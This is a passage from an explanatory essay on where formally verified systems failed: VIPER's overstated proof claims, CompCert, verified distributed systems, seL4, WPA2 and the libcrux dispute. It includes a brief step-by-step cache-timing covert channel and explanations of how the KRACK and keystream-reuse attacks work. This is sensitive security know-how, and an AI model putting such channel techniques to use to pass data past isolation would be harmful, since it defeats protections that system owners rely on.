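Computational Logic of Austin, Texas, where Brock and Hunt worked, showed that such a proof was possible with its own processor, the FM8502. The processor's specification includes what Brock and Hunt call an oracle, an extra parameter that represents resets and memory replies at unpredictable moments. The company proved that the processor meets this specification however long the memory takes to respond. The proof used one logic from the gates upwards, which avoided the hand translations, and it related the hardware's arithmetic to ordinary integers. This made the FM8502 a good enough foundation for a verified assembler and compiler.

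However, nobody had yet translated the FM8502's gates into a commercial design language, whereas two British companies had developed VIPER in three manufacturing technologies. Some of VIPER's difficulties came from having to work with manufacturers' languages and schedules. MacKenzie also notes that Computational Logic could be seen as a rival. This probably did not distort the review much, because Cohn had independently reached a similar conclusion and Cullyer agreed with the criticisms.

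### From research paper to advertisement

Almost from the start, the claims made for VIPER went beyond what had been proved. In a paper written at the end of 1986, Cullyer and Pygott said they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level designs conformed to the specification, though MacKenzie notes that they also made clear that part of the chain of proof was unfinished. In a 1987 report, Kershaw warned that mathematical proof "is not meaningful for a physical object", but then stated that formal techniques had shown that the design implied the top-level specification. Cohn had not finished that part of the proof when Kershaw wrote this, and she never completed it.

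Advertisements for VIPER left out the warnings. Charter Technologies, a small company licensed to sell VIPER development tools, promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it" in a December 1987 brochure. Cohn found the same words on RSRE's own registration form for a VIPER symposium in September 1988. A consultant wrote in a VIPER newsletter that "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform to this specification". MacKenzie describes the technical press as "unrestrained in its welcome".

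Cohn answered that the first statement, which referred to a proof about a chip, could have been just careless wording. The second could be called a false claim, because to her knowledge nobody had produced a formal proof at or near the level of the gates. She warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took such assertions to mean that the design could not fail. She also guessed that, in a very hazardous system, a design verified only at a fairly abstract level was not yet significantly safer than any other. Her guess concerned only what the proof contributed. VIPER may well have been safer than its competitors because of its simplicity and how readily it stopped, but those advantages did not depend on a proof.

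RSRE was slow to change its wording. A year after Cohn reported that her proof was incomplete, Kershaw still wrote in the abstract of *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* (1989) that "a complete chain of proof exists" between the gates and the specification. By 1990, Kershaw was describing a partial proof. Pygott's revised specification, published in June of that year, presents the chain of proofs as "an attempt to show" that the designs were correct.

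### The verdict for NASA and Kershaw's reply

Brock and Hunt interviewed the designers and the Cambridge researchers in April 1989. They concluded that VIPER had been verified only in the traditional engineering sense, through extensive simulation and informal checking, and that claims of formal verification were "unfounded". In their view, formal verification would have required finishing Cohn's proof, proving the 32-bit arithmetic unit correct, defining integers in the top-level specification and making the whole gate-level check more rigorous. But they admired the attempt, and thought the team had specified the chip's behaviour more thoroughly than conventional methods would have allowed.

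RSRE received a draft that autumn with handwritten notes from Cullyer, who had left to become a professor at Warwick. He had written "agreed" repeatedly in the margin.

Kershaw replied in the foreword to the published review that he was confident the implementation was correct. He based this confidence on careful but informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. He accepted that the proof was incomplete about the meaning of computer arithmetic. He also conceded, citing Fetzer, that strictly speaking nobody can claim a proof of any physical device.

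The concession to Fetzer was correct, but it did not answer the main criticism. Fetzer's objection was that a proof cannot cover a physical chip, and replacing the word "chip" with "design" in the brochure would have resolved it. Brock and Hunt objected that links between one mathematical description of VIPER and another were missing. Such links can be proved, and the FM8502 project had largely supplied them for its own processor.

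Kershaw was more persuasive about what RSRE had done besides proof. Two VIPER 1A chips could run together and check each other, which protects against component failure. This does not help if both chips have the same design fault, the danger that formal methods are meant to reduce. RSRE was also paying for a second, independent gate-level design in a different technology, in case the design software or the manufacturing process introduced a fault that no proof would cover.

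### The customers and the court

VIPER did not sell well, and the proof was only one of the reasons. The chip was too slow and simple for many applications, and customers preferred familiar processors with known bugs. Government policy prevented the ministry from making its contractors use VIPER. MacKenzie found that one defence project and one civil project had adopted it by the time of the lawsuit.

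The civil customer was Teknis International Railroad Systems of Adelaide, which was using VIPER in a system to control signals and level crossings for Australia's national railway. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* article about it of 5 July 1990. Teknis had been working with the chip for 18 months, on a project worth 12 million Australian dollars, when it learned of the critical reports. It wanted assurances that VIPER could do what the ministry and its partners said, and threatened the ministry and Charter with legal action for misrepresentation.

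Marconi, which made VIPER circuits, was also uneasy. It had asked the ministry for a meeting about what anyone could guarantee, but the ministry had cancelled it. Marconi had seen neither Cohn's report nor the NASA review. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's findings until mid-1989, although she had delivered them to RSRE in May 1988. The companies selling and building the chip apparently learned what the proof covered much later than the people who had commissioned it.

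The ministry told *Computer Weekly* that the issue was "a matter of interpretation of the words used", and that nothing was absolutely fail-safe. It also said that no VIPER chip was known to have failed and that the design had no known faults. Both statements seem to have been true, and MacKenzie confirms that no bug had been found in the chips. But they don't show that the design had been proved correct. Teknis could have bought many other processors without known faults. It had chosen one that came with a claim of proof, and that claim, at least about the gate-level design, was not a matter of interpretation.

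Charter first sought compensation for its losses informally, then complained to members of parliament and the press. In January 1991 it sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by claiming a proof. Charter had printed the same claim in its own brochure, so its complaint makes sense only if it had trusted what RSRE told it, as a small company without logicians would probably have had to do. The ministry contested the case vigorously, and its defence remained confidential. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ever ruled on whether VIPER had been proved correct.

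MacKenzie (1991), in a *Nature* article also called *The fangs of the VIPER*, took the controversy as evidence of a fundamental disagreement about what proof means. There was some disagreement of this kind. After the case collapsed, Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, argued that if only machine-checked deductions count as proof, most of mathematics is unproved. He thought the informal arguments that satisfy mathematicians and other engineers should be good enough here too.

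Thomas's general point is reasonable, but it does not justify the claims about VIPER. Cullyer's hand proof was the kind of argument Thomas had in mind, and it was invalid. The designers had checked the additions, subtractions and comparisons in the block model by reading through Cohn's results and finding no obvious error, which a mathematician would not accept even as an informal proof. They were also not using the word in Thomas's sense. According to Cohn, they understood verification as she did, to mean a complete formal proof in an explicit logic. VIPER was not proved correct by that standard, as the designers eventually acknowledged.

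## Where were the faults when verified systems failed?

VIPER's designers never finished their proof, but nobody found a fault in the chips. Several later teams did finish their proofs, and people then found faults in their systems. How much this counts against verification depends on where the faults were. A fault in proved code would suggest that the proof had failed in its main purpose, while a fault elsewhere would mean that the proof had covered too little.

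### A verified compiler under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces do what the C program requires. Its front end translates the program into an internal form, its middle end rewrites that form to make the program faster, and its back end turns the result into processor instructions. In early versions, the proof did not cover the whole front end.

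In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning. The standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

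In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. All eleven compilers crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

CompCert's first wrong result came from a function that takes an unsigned number `x` and contains one line:

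`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

The function compares −1 with `1 && x`, which is either 0 or 1. Since −1 is less than both, the function should return 1, but it returned 0 when compiled with CompCert. CompCert had treated the comparison as unsigned instead of signed, so −1 became the 32-bit number 4,294,967,295, which is greater than 1. This bug and five like it were in the unverified part of CompCert's front end.

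Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction reserves memory for a function and stores the amount in a 16-bit field, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert produced this instruction with the value −44,432. The model set no limit on the field, so the proof did not rule out values that don't fit in the real instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the program that encodes the instructions, would reject such values, and it did reject them. The team also made CompCert itself crash a handful of times.

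Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time. This is unusually good evidence for verification, because Csmith was designed to find middle-end bugs and the same tests had exposed them in all the other compilers.

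Csmith searched other places much less. Its programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, and it was poor at finding departures from the C standard. John Regehr, one of its creators, was still working on this kind of problem years later. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) mentions his post about keeping such tools from "Looking Only Where the Light is Good".

These figures describe compilers from 2011 and earlier. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to the conversions between number types that had caused the front-end bugs. Ordinary compilers, which had no such proof, improved too. The crash rates of both GCC and LLVM had fallen at least a thousandfold over the versions the team tested.

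### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system often keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service keeps running if one fails. The servers follow a protocol to stay consistent even when messages get lost or arrive twice. These protocols are hard to program correctly.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, simulated network and disk errors, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols and found none. However, they found 16 bugs elsewhere:

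| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The interface code, which the study calls the shim layer, connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Nobody had proved it correct, and most of its bugs came from assumptions that were false in practice. Verdi's server was written on the assumption that one network read would return a whole request, and it crashed when it received only part of one. It also used line breaks to separate commands without checking for line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could insert extra commands. When it saved a snapshot of its data, it erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, and a crash in between lost data.

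Chapar used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but sent its messages by UDP, which can drop or duplicate them. In one test, a client stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A duplicate of the first message arrived late, and the server put "NA" back.

One of Verdi's eight bugs is harder to classify. A function generated from proved code built a list of the entries a slow server had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the program. The proof was valid for a machine with unlimited memory, much as Bentley's proof of binary search was valid for integers of unlimited size. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug, but a user could reasonably say that proved code had crashed.

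In IronFleet, a client that gets no answer sends its request again, and the server has to avoid carrying it out twice. The bug was that the specification did not require this. The server did it correctly, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable the feature, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider the omission a bug. They said that they had known about it and that linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, does not, as they understand it, include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, the faulty specification was a check in an example program that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so the check could never fail.

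The bugs in IronFleet's tools were more alarming. When the prover crashed, the build tool accepted any program as verified, even one that asserted a contradiction, because it read only the verifier's first message and missed a second one reporting the crash. This could easily happen because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. None of these faults were in the parts of the tools that reason about proofs.

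Fonseca and colleagues explain why the proved parts held up so well. A single programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary software, but in proved code the specification or the verifier must also contain a mistake that hides the first one.

For comparison, the researchers looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the 12 protocol bugs show that competent teams still make the kind of mistake that the proofs had apparently prevented.

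Bugs in the protocol code made up only about 2% of the reports. The code for storing data on a single server had 230 bugs, and management tools had 160. The verified prototypes had few such features. A company that replaced only the protocol code with a verified version would still have had almost all of the bugs in the sample.

The study set off a short argument on a mailing list for safety engineers. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, thought it misleading to quote the 16 bugs without mentioning that none were protocol bugs. Jones (2017) replied under the same title that verification should be compared with other methods of checking software, given the same resources. That is a fair demand, but neither the compiler study nor this one makes the comparison. They show that verification works well where people apply it, but not that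 it is the best use of a limited budget.

### seL4 and timing

The seL4 kernel has much more extensive proofs than these prototypes. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. Later proofs added integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that it cannot learn data without permission. These proofs apply only to certain processors and settings. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

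Unlike the other proofs, the confidentiality proof has to assume that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 project states that this assumption is false. The proof covers the places where the kernel stores information, but not how long operations take. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) says the approach "has no concept of time".

Time can carry information because programs share parts of the processor. Suppose that a program with access to a secret wants to pass it to a spy program, and that the kernel forbids them to communicate. Both use the same cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. They can pass one bit as follows:

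1. The spy reads enough of its own data to fill the cache.
2. To send a 1, the other program reads a lot of its own data, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The spy reads its data again and measures the time. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

Neither program has touched the other's memory, so no rule in the model has been broken.

In January 2018, researchers announced two serious attacks of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, modern processors start executing instructions before they determine whether those instructions should run. If the instructions should not have run, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and a program can detect them by timing its reads. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on vulnerable chips. Spectre caused other programs to leak their own data.

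Shortly before the announcement, someone on the seL4 mailing list asked about leaks that reveal where a kernel sits in memory. Adrian replied that seL4 didn't need to do anything about them, because it lacked the bugs that hiding the kernel's location is meant to make harder to exploit. But he also called using timing to observe other programs "a known and currently unsolvable" problem. In the thread *x86 kernel address space side channels*, a contributor explained that software could stop Meltdown by separating the kernel's memory mappings from those of ordinary programs. Some forms of Spectre were harder to stop, because they used a part of the processor that software could not practically clear.

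In April 2018, seL4 (2018) added defences against both attacks on x86 processors. By default, the Spectre defence protected only the kernel and did not stop ordinary programs from attacking each other. The project's feature table lists both defences as unverified.

Meltdown and Spectre showed that a system can satisfy a theorem called confidentiality and still leak secrets, though they did not refute any seL4 theorem. In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that operating systems should provide "time protection" as well as memory protection. The kernel would either divide each shared part of the processor between programs or clear that part before switching between them, and it would make every switch take the same time.

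*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no instruction for clearing some of their shared parts, so no kernel could have closed every channel on them. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on a RISC-V processor that has the missing instructions, and is now extending the seL4 proofs to cover timing on this kind of hardware.

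Sison also describes a gap between seL4's abstract specification and its reference manual. Programmers who build on seL4 rely on the manual, but the proofs are about the specification, and nobody has yet proved that the specification satisfies everything stated in the manual. His group has nearly finished such proofs for some cases.

### Later faults in seL4

seL4's July 2024 release fixed three security faults, all in configurations or parts of the kernel without proofs (seL4, 2024). The November 2025 release fixed another, in an unverified x86 configuration (seL4, 2025). The notes for the March 2026 release list no security faults (seL4, 2026).

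The next release, seL4 (2026), fixed three faults in July 2026, two of which affected verified configurations. One, present in every earlier version, allowed a program with enough authority to crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel's specification rules out crashes, but the proof assumes that cache operations are correct, and in this case they were not. The other could corrupt a processor register when the kernel switched between programs, an operation the proof also assumes is correct. The third fault, in an unverified x86 configuration, could let an attacker run any code with the kernel's full powers.

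That makes seven security faults in two years. Two were in verified configurations, but none were in code that the proofs cover. The July 2026 release also fixed several bugs that engineers had found while verifying a new version of the kernel for real-time systems.

The count is already out of date. The seL4 project has since released version 17.0.0 after auditing the code that its proofs do not cover, and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. The audit found faults only outside the proofs because it looked only there. Still, this is a sensible way to use a list of assumptions. The kernel has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to Heiser (2026), and auditors can use the proofs to decide which lines to read first.

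### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, the security standard that most Wi-Fi networks used in 2017, had a proof of a different kind. It concerned the design of a protocol rather than any particular program. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The device replies with a random number of its own. Both sides can now calculate the same fresh encryption key from these numbers and a secret they already share.
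3. The access point confirms that it has the key. The device then installs the key and starts using it.
4. The device acknowledges the third message.

In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford University proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium published KRACK, a key reinstallation attack on the handshake.

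The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point doesn't receive it, so it resends the third message, and the device installs the same key again. WPA2 encrypts each packet with a combination of the key and a packet number, and that combination must never repeat. Reinstalling the key resets the packet number, so the device starts to reuse old combinations.

Encryption of this kind produces a stream of bits from the key and the packet number, and flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. Suppose that the same stream, 0110, encrypts two messages. The message 1010 becomes 1100, and the message 0011 becomes 0101. The encrypted messages differ in the first and last positions, and so do the originals, because the stream flipped the same positions in both. An attacker who has both encrypted messages and can guess the first original, 1010, can therefore flip its first and last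 bits to get the second, 0011, without the key.

Both proved properties remained true. The 2005 model included the messages and the calculation of the key, but not the installation of the key or the resetting of the packet number. The fault was in the standard itself, so a device could be vulnerable because its programmers had followed the standard correctly. Some Android and Linux devices were more vulnerable because their software erased the key from memory after the first installation and then installed an all-zero key.

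Vendors fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a more detailed model that includes key installation and packet numbers. They could use it to find the KRACK attacks and prove that the repaired protocol resists them. Formal methods could therefore have caught the fault in 2005 if someone had thought to model key installation.

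Even a complete proof of a protocol's design would not cover the programs that implement it. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* makes this point about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis sells software testing, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it also thinks that starting without a formal specification would produce far more bugs.

### A compression program proved in Lean

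lean-zip is a program for compressing files, written and proved correct in Lean by ten AI agents. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than 2^30 bytes, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan published a test of it under the title *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

Gopinathan gave the program to an AI agent, Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude ran 16 copies of a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found two bugs, neither in the proved code.

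The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It may then copy far more data into them, overwriting the memory that follows. This is the same kind of overflow that broke the binary search, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

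The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had written any theorems about. The code relied on the size listed in a file without checking it. If a tiny file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

Some readers reasonably objected that the title suggests a mistake in the proof or the proved code. The bug was in the runtime, which is separate from the kernel that checks proofs, so it gave no reason to doubt any theorem. A soundness bug in the kernel would have been far more serious. Others answered that people run whole programs, and that someone whose computer has been attacked will not care which part was at fault. Gopinathan was responding to an announcement that had overstated the verification by presenting lean-zip as verified from end to end. The post's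 title overstated the problem, but its body is accurate and calls the clean result for the proved code the remarkable finding.

The clean result is also weaker evidence for the theorems than it looks. The theorem quoted above applies only to files that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas a fuzzer mostly supplies damaged or malicious ones. The tools were also best at detecting faults, such as reading beyond the end of an array, that Lean's design largely prevents even in programs without proofs. The test shows that the code uses memory very safely, but it is probably weaker evidence that the code compresses data correctly.

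### Comparing the locations

| Case | Proved part | Specification or model | Unproved code | Tools, runtime or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | None found | 2 | 6 | None found |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | None found in the protocols | 2 | 11, one of them in code generated from proved code | 3 |
| seL4, Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | None found | Timing left out | None involved | Processor leaks |
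| seL4 releases, July 2024 to July 2026 | None found | None listed | 7 | None listed |
| WPA2, 2017 | None found | Key installation left out | Some devices installed a key of zeros | None involved |
| lean-zip, 2026 | None found | None found | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out the handful of crashes in CompCert, because Yang and colleagues do not say which part caused them.

The column for proved parts contains no faults, but this is partly a matter of definition. If proved code misbehaves, the specification allowed the behaviour, an assumption was false, or the proof checker was wrong. In each case people will record the fault in another column, as happened with Verdi's stack overflow. The column would look much the same even if the proofs had established nothing useful. The better evidence for verification is that proved code did well where comparable code did badly, which the compiler study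 shows most clearly.

Critics can point out that the faults at the edges of the proofs were serious. They let attackers read Wi-Fi traffic, insert commands into a database and crash a verified kernel. A proof does not protect users from attacks on parts of the system it does not cover.

The search methods also affect the numbers in the table. Fuzzers are good at finding crashes and memory faults, which are easy for a machine to recognise. An omission from a specification causes no crash, so a person has to notice it, and the small numbers in that column are probably too low. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware. They also caution against generalising from three systems and 16 bugs.

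The boundary between proved and unproved code is sometimes easy to find and to move. Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in interface code that was usually a few hundred lines long, and the testing tools they built for it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its interface code. CompCert's developer extended the proof to cover the code that had failed.

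Omissions from a model are harder to deal with, because there may be no code to inspect. The seL4 team had identified timing as a gap, so a careful customer could have planned for it. But for WPA2, twelve years passed between the proof and the discovery that it mattered when a key was installed.

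## What did the 2026 dispute over verified cryptographic code show?

In February 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi began publishing faults in software from Cryspen, a company that promoted its cryptographic library libcrux as formally verified. Most were in unproved code, like the faults in CompCert and seL4. A few were in the specifications and proofs, and survived because the usual build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them.

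### The libraries and what Cryspen claimed

According to Cryspen's *About us*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Franziskus Kiefer and Jonathan Protzenko founded the company in December 2021 to adapt verification tools from research laboratories for commercial software. The libcrux library is written in the programming language Rust and includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two devices to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Both are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A second library, hpke-rs, implements HPKE, a standard way of encrypting messages to the holder of a public key.

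The messaging app Signal uses libcrux's ML-KEM code. bshastry's *Roughly one in twelve* puts Signal's daily users at about 40 million. The remote-login program OpenSSH contains code extracted from libcrux. Both Signal and the group-messaging library OpenMLS depend on hpke-rs.

An early description of the ML-KEM package, preserved by Lib.rs, said without qualification that it "is formally verified using hax and F*". F* is a language for writing programs and proofs, and hax is Cryspen's tool for translating Rust into F*. Cryspen's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* claimed that the company's implementations compute the right results, never crash and never let secrets influence which instructions run.

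By July 2025 the package's description, which survives in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), was more carefully worded. It listed parts of two versions of the code as verified, a portable one and one for Intel's AVX2 instructions, and linked to a file with details. It did not describe any of the version for ARM processors, which most phones use, as verified.

### How the dispute unfolded

In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported the first fault, which was that libcrux produced different ML-DSA keys from the same starting value on two ARM computers. One computer lacked an instruction that libcrux uses for hashing, so it ran replacement code that had not been proved correct and was wrong. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) criticizes Cryspen for fixing this without announcing it, and says that an outside developer had to file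 the only security advisory. Symbolic Software is the consultancy of Kobeissi, who began his own audit in January.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–5 February | Kobeissi submitted fixes for four faults, then published the faults and a first version of *Verification Theatre*. Cryspen closed his submissions and blocked his account. |
| 9 February | Cryspen merged fixes for the faults. |
| 12 February | Bhargavan replied for Cryspen. Kobeissi published three faults in libcrux's specifications and proofs. |
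| 13 February | Cryspen issued a security advisory for hpke-rs. |
| 17 February | Kobeissi published three faults in libcrux's ML-DSA code and specifications. |
| 7 March | Kobeissi published five faults in other Cryspen projects. |
| By 25 March | Cryspen submitted new advisories with much higher severity ratings. |
| 6 April | Kobeissi submitted a paper criticising Hax. |
| 25 June | Kobeissi posted the last listed revision of *Verification Theatre*. Cryspen announced a spin-off, CE Labs. |

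Much of the quarrel was about conduct. In Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), Kobeissi accuses Cryspen of closing his proposed fixes and then copying them without credit. Cryspen called his disclosures irresponsible and said they put users at risk. This criticism had some basis, because he published the details within two days of submitting the fixes, before users had a corrected release. Valsorda told *The Register* that the affair looked increasingly like harassment of open-source maintainers, though he thought the most serious fault was probably real.

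Cryspen's handling of the advisories is harder to defend. Its notice of 13 February, reproduced in GCVE's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026), is titled "Bug fixes" and describes the worst fault as a "potential overflow in context counter". RustSec's later advisory for the same fault, *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Someone who read only the first notice could easily have put off the update. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post strongly on Kobeissi's side, reports that Bhargavan conceded to *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories". The current text of the February notice credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults.

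In later versions of his texts, Kobeissi blames CE Labs instead of Cryspen. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains that the new company took over cryptographic engineering under Kiefer, while Cryspen kept the verification tools under Bhargavan. Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), dated 19 August, covers some of the February faults and already lists CE Labs as libcrux's vendor. Because of the substitution, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) has CE Labs replying to Kobeissi in February, four months before the spin-off.

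Kobeissi also had a commercial interest. Symbolic Software sells security audits and formal verification, and in May it released a direct rival to hpke-rs. Cryspen also sold cryptographic consulting. But anyone can check the findings against the published code, and Cryspen accepted several by fixing the faults.

### Faults in code without proofs

The revised *Verification Theatre* describes thirteen vulnerabilities. Kobeissi places nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs, and he counts eleven of the thirteen as new. His blog gives a total of sixteen, apparently by adding the five faults of 7 March to those eleven.

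The nine issues vary greatly in seriousness. One reduced the number of possible signing keys from 2^256 to 2^251, which is still far too many to search. Another was that libcrux accepts two forms of the same signature, which Bitcoin's rules forbid but the general signature standard allows.

The counter in hpke-rs was more dangerous. HPKE encrypts each message with a key and a number, and that combination must never repeat, as in WPA2. hpke-rs took the number from a 32-bit counter. Rust normally stops a program when a counter overflows in test builds, but in the release builds that people use, this counter returned to zero without an error after 2^32 messages, about 4.3 billion. At a thousand messages a second, this would take about 50 days. Programs that set up a new encryption context for each message were safe.

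Symbolic Software argued that formal verification is not designed to catch faults like these, but that seems wrong for the counter. Hax requires a proof that the result of every ordinary Rust addition fits in its integer type, and nobody could have proved this for a counter with no effective limit. The fault remained because nobody had verified that part of hpke-rs. Trying to verify it would have exposed the fault, much as a proof about 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed the one in binary search.

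The byte-order fault affected Signal's users directly. A byte can hold numbers only up to 255, so programs split larger numbers across several bytes, which can be stored in either order. In two bytes, the number 1 is 00 01 in one order and 01 00 in the other. A program that reads 00 01 in the wrong order gets 256.

Signal's post-quantum ratchet regularly renews the keys of a conversation. It splits ML-KEM into steps, which a copy of its code in Docs.rs' *spqr-syft* shows:

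1. The first device creates a key pair and divides the public key into a 64-byte header and a 1,152-byte remainder.
2. From the header alone, the second device computes a shared secret and the first 960 bytes of the encrypted reply. It saves 2,080 bytes of working data.
3. Once it has the remainder, the second device reads the saved data back and computes the last 128 bytes of the reply.
4. The first device uses the complete reply and its private key to compute the same secret.

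libcrux has different versions of the underlying code for different processors, and they did not agree on byte order. If a number changes when a device reads its saved data, for example, the last part of the reply will be wrong. The two devices then compute different secrets, and neither can decrypt what the other sends. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, reports that decryption failed for users of several operating systems until Cryspen fixed the fault.

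Separate proofs about the arithmetic in each version would not reveal such a mismatch. A test on one machine can also miss it if the same version writes and reads the data. OpenSSH's developers had already fixed another byte-order fault in code extracted from libcrux (djm, 2024, *fix ML-KEM768x25519 KEX on big-endian systems*).

### A wrong specification

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three of the four faults that Kobeissi places inside the verification boundary. The easiest to understand is a wrong constant.

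ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses them to d bits, where d is 1, 4, 5, 10 or 11. To decompress a d-bit number y, the standard takes 3329 × y / 2^d and rounds it to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half of the denominator to the numerator, dividing, and dropping the remainder. Half of 2^d is 2^(d−1), which gives

(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

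The decompression formula in the F* specification had 1664 in place of 2^(d−1). 1664 belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3329 rather than 2^d, and Bhargavan had apparently used it in both.

| d | y | Result under the standard | Result under the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of d, not for all five as Symbolic Software says. The exception is d = 11, where the correct constant is 1024. The numerator is therefore too large by 640, which changes the result for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs. Zero, for instance, still decompresses to zero.

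The mistake is still serious. ML-KEM uses d = 1 for the bits of the message it encrypts. A 0 should become 0 and a 1 should become 1,665, which are as far apart as possible because the numbers wrap round after 3,328. ML-KEM deliberately adds small random errors, and the recipient recovers each bit by checking which of the two numbers is nearer. Under the specification, a 0 becomes 832, which is at the edge of the range the recipient reads as 0, so an error of +1 would turn it into a 1.

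A program that followed the specification would therefore have garbled messages. Running the specification on official test data, as Microsoft's engineers can do with theirs, should have exposed the mistake. libcrux's Rust code, however, used the correct formula.

The first version of the specification also left out a step in encryption. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a form that is quick to multiply, and must convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification included this second conversion for one part of the ciphertext but not the other. The Rust code was again correct, as was the English comment above it, but the formal statement attached to the code contained the same mistake as the specification.

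### Proofs that the build never ran

An attempt to prove that the correct Rust code met these wrong specifications should have failed. Nobody saw it fail because the build configured F* to admit the proof, which means accepting the statement without checking it. Engineers often admit an unfinished step so they can work on later ones. In libcrux, the build admitted the whole module that linked the encryption code to its specification.

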